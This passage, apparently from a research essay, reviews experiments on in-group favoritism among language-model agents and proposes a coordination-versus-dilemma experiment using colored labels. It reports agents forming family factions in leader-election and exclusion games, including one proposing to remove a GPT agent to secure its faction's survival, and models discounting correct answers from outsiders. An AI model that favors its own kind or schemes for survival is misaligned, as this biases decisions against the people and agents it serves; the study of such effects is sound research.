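The instructions may also have given agents a reason to compete. Del Giudice and colleagues designed games in which nobody gains from favoring a family, but according to the prompt for the leader election, the leader will speak to humans for the group and pass on their orders. The prompt presents a deadlock as the end of the process, not as a loss for anyone. An agent could reasonably think that getting a leader like itself mattered more than getting a leader quickly.

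Under the prompt's rules for the exclusion game, agents win if few enough of them remain, but the prompt doesn't specify whether a removed agent shares the win. An agent trying to survive would need allies. The target number of survivors was the size of the smallest family, so all the survivors could come from one family. This made family alliances workable, which may be why factions were stronger in this game. One agent proposed removing a GPT so that the GPTs would fall from three to two while every other faction kept three.

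So the agents may have been playing a contest instead of a pure coordination game. If so, the study supports neither account very strongly. The cooperation account is about helping insiders at some sacrifice, but agents gave up nothing by voting for an insider, and the labels didn't give them the information that the coordination account requires.

The result does fit Chen's finding that labels have large effects when agents give up nothing by favoring insiders. It also suggests that agents don't always need to see favoritism before showing it themselves. In the first round of one exclusion game, a GPT-OSS model labeled as a Nemotron planned to work with other Nemotrons.

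Factions could strengthen as agents talk. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha and colleagues measured how a language model's trust in a speaker changed after a new statement. Their equations predict that agreement builds trust, and trust changed in the predicted direction in 86 percent of 712 cases. Agents that start by voting with others who share their label would agree with them more often and so come to trust them more.

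### Other experiments with empty labels

Labels also affect which answers agents adopt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without groups, models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The rate was 16.4 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own arbitrary color group and 4.2 percent when they belonged to the other group.

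The models thus discounted outsiders more than they favored insiders. In the human experiments that Balliet and colleagues reviewed, people mainly treated insiders especially well. The comparison is loose, though, because those experiments studied cooperation and this one studied belief.

Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the difference. They then followed insiders 8.0 percent of the time and outsiders 4.8 percent. This makes it more likely that the bias came from a quick association than from the models working out that labels were useful. But reasoning didn't prevent factions among Del Giudice and colleagues' agents, many of which wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before they voted. Reasoning may reduce favoritism less when agents are choosing whom to support than when a question has a right answer.

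Because the peers were always wrong, ignoring outsiders did the models no harm. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested outsiders who were right. They gave each agent a description of a person to play and let it hear from one peer with a similar description and one with a different one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved when the similar peer was right but largely ignored the dissimilar peer's correct answers. This preference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions.

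Favoring a similar source can be rational, since people with similar backgrounds may understand a question the same way. But here an agent couldn't tell from the descriptions who was right, and, as with the colored groups, no agent gained by agreeing with another.

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) let twenty agents build relationships over 500 turns. The agents ran on one of six small open models, and each belonged to a group called Kappa or Tilon. In each turn, an agent met a random peer and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize. Each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount.

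Agents trusted insiders and outsiders equally when labels were hidden, but when labels were visible, trust in insiders ended up higher by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model. Agents mostly complimented or cooperated with insiders more and were neutral to outsiders more often. They did not gossip or criticize more.

In the main version of Lee's experiment, agents lost nothing by acting kindly. In another version, they could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten turns. The gap in trust shrank under this limit in all six models, though only slightly in two, even though agents that valued helping insiders might have saved these actions for them. Chen's label effect also fell when giving meant a loss for the giver, but Lee's result is weaker evidence because the limit also left agents with fewer ways to raise anyone's trust.

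Agents' tendency to favor their own group probably comes in part from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" and found biases similar to people's.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave agents labels that predicted real conventions, and none compared a coordination game with a dilemma. An experiment could do both with 20 copies of one model, ten labeled blue and ten labeled gold, so that the groups differed only in their labels.

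Each agent would learn one of two report formats and be unable to use the other. In some societies, nine of the ten blue agents would use the first format and nine of the ten gold agents the second. In the rest, each color group would be split evenly between the two formats. Agents would do practice jobs in which they saw each partner's color and whether their formats matched, so they could learn whether color predicted format.

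The experimenter would then start two copies of every agent from the same memory, and have one play a coordination game and the other a dilemma. Neither game could then influence the other, which is hard to arrange with people. In the coordination game, each partner earns 1 from a job, plus 0.5 if their formats match, and an agent can pay for a partner of its own color. In the dilemma, the agent is assigned a partner and can give up 1 to give the partner 3.

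When color predicts format, a typical blue agent uses the same format as eight of the nine other blue agents but only one of the ten gold ones. Another blue agent is therefore worth about 0.39 more to it than a gold one. When each group is evenly divided between formats, members of an agent's own group have no advantage.

Chen's results make it necessary to vary one more thing. Before the games, agents would read a log of an unrelated task in which the others had either favored their own color or treated everyone alike. The log would cover only dealings between other agents, so the reader would have no favors to repay. The explanations would then predict:

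| | Coordination game, color predicts format | Coordination game, color uninformative | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination account** | Pay up to 0.39 for an insider | Pay nothing | Help nobody |
| **Cooperation account** | No favoritism | No favoritism | Help insiders only |
| **Copying** | Same as in the log | Same as in the log | Same as in the log |

More than one row could be right. An agent that paid for insiders when color was informative and also made sacrifices for them in the dilemma would have two reasons for favoritism.

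The most informative agents would be those that use the other group's format, such as the one blue agent that uses the gold format. It matches none of the other blue agents and nine of the ten gold ones, so a gold partner is worth 0.45 more to it than a blue one. It would be using color to coordinate if it chose gold partners, but showing loyalty, copying others or misunderstanding the game if it paid for blue ones. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter should ask each agent beforehand how likely it is to match a blue partner and a gold one.

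Points should also be worth something to the agents. For example, agents could exchange them for extra attempts at a task they have instructions to finish, so that giving points away would leave them with fewer attempts. The prompts should specify who wins and what happens if the agents fail to agree, since Del Giudice and colleagues' games left some doubt about both.

Letting groups develop their own formats would be more realistic than assigning formats, but harder to control. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, depending on the number of agents. A first experiment would avoid that problem by assigning formats and keeping the group size fixed.

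The design needs four kinds of society because color may or may not predict format, and the log may show either favoritism or equal treatment. Eight societies of each kind, as in Chen's main comparisons, and four wordings of the prompt would require 128 societies per model. Running all eighteen of Chen's models would take 2,304 societies, about half as many as Chen ran, though each would be larger. The models that split evenly would be worth including. If GPT-6 Astra ignored color in the dilemma but paid for insiders when color predicted format, that would be good evidence that coordination alone can make an otherwise even-handed agent favor its own group.
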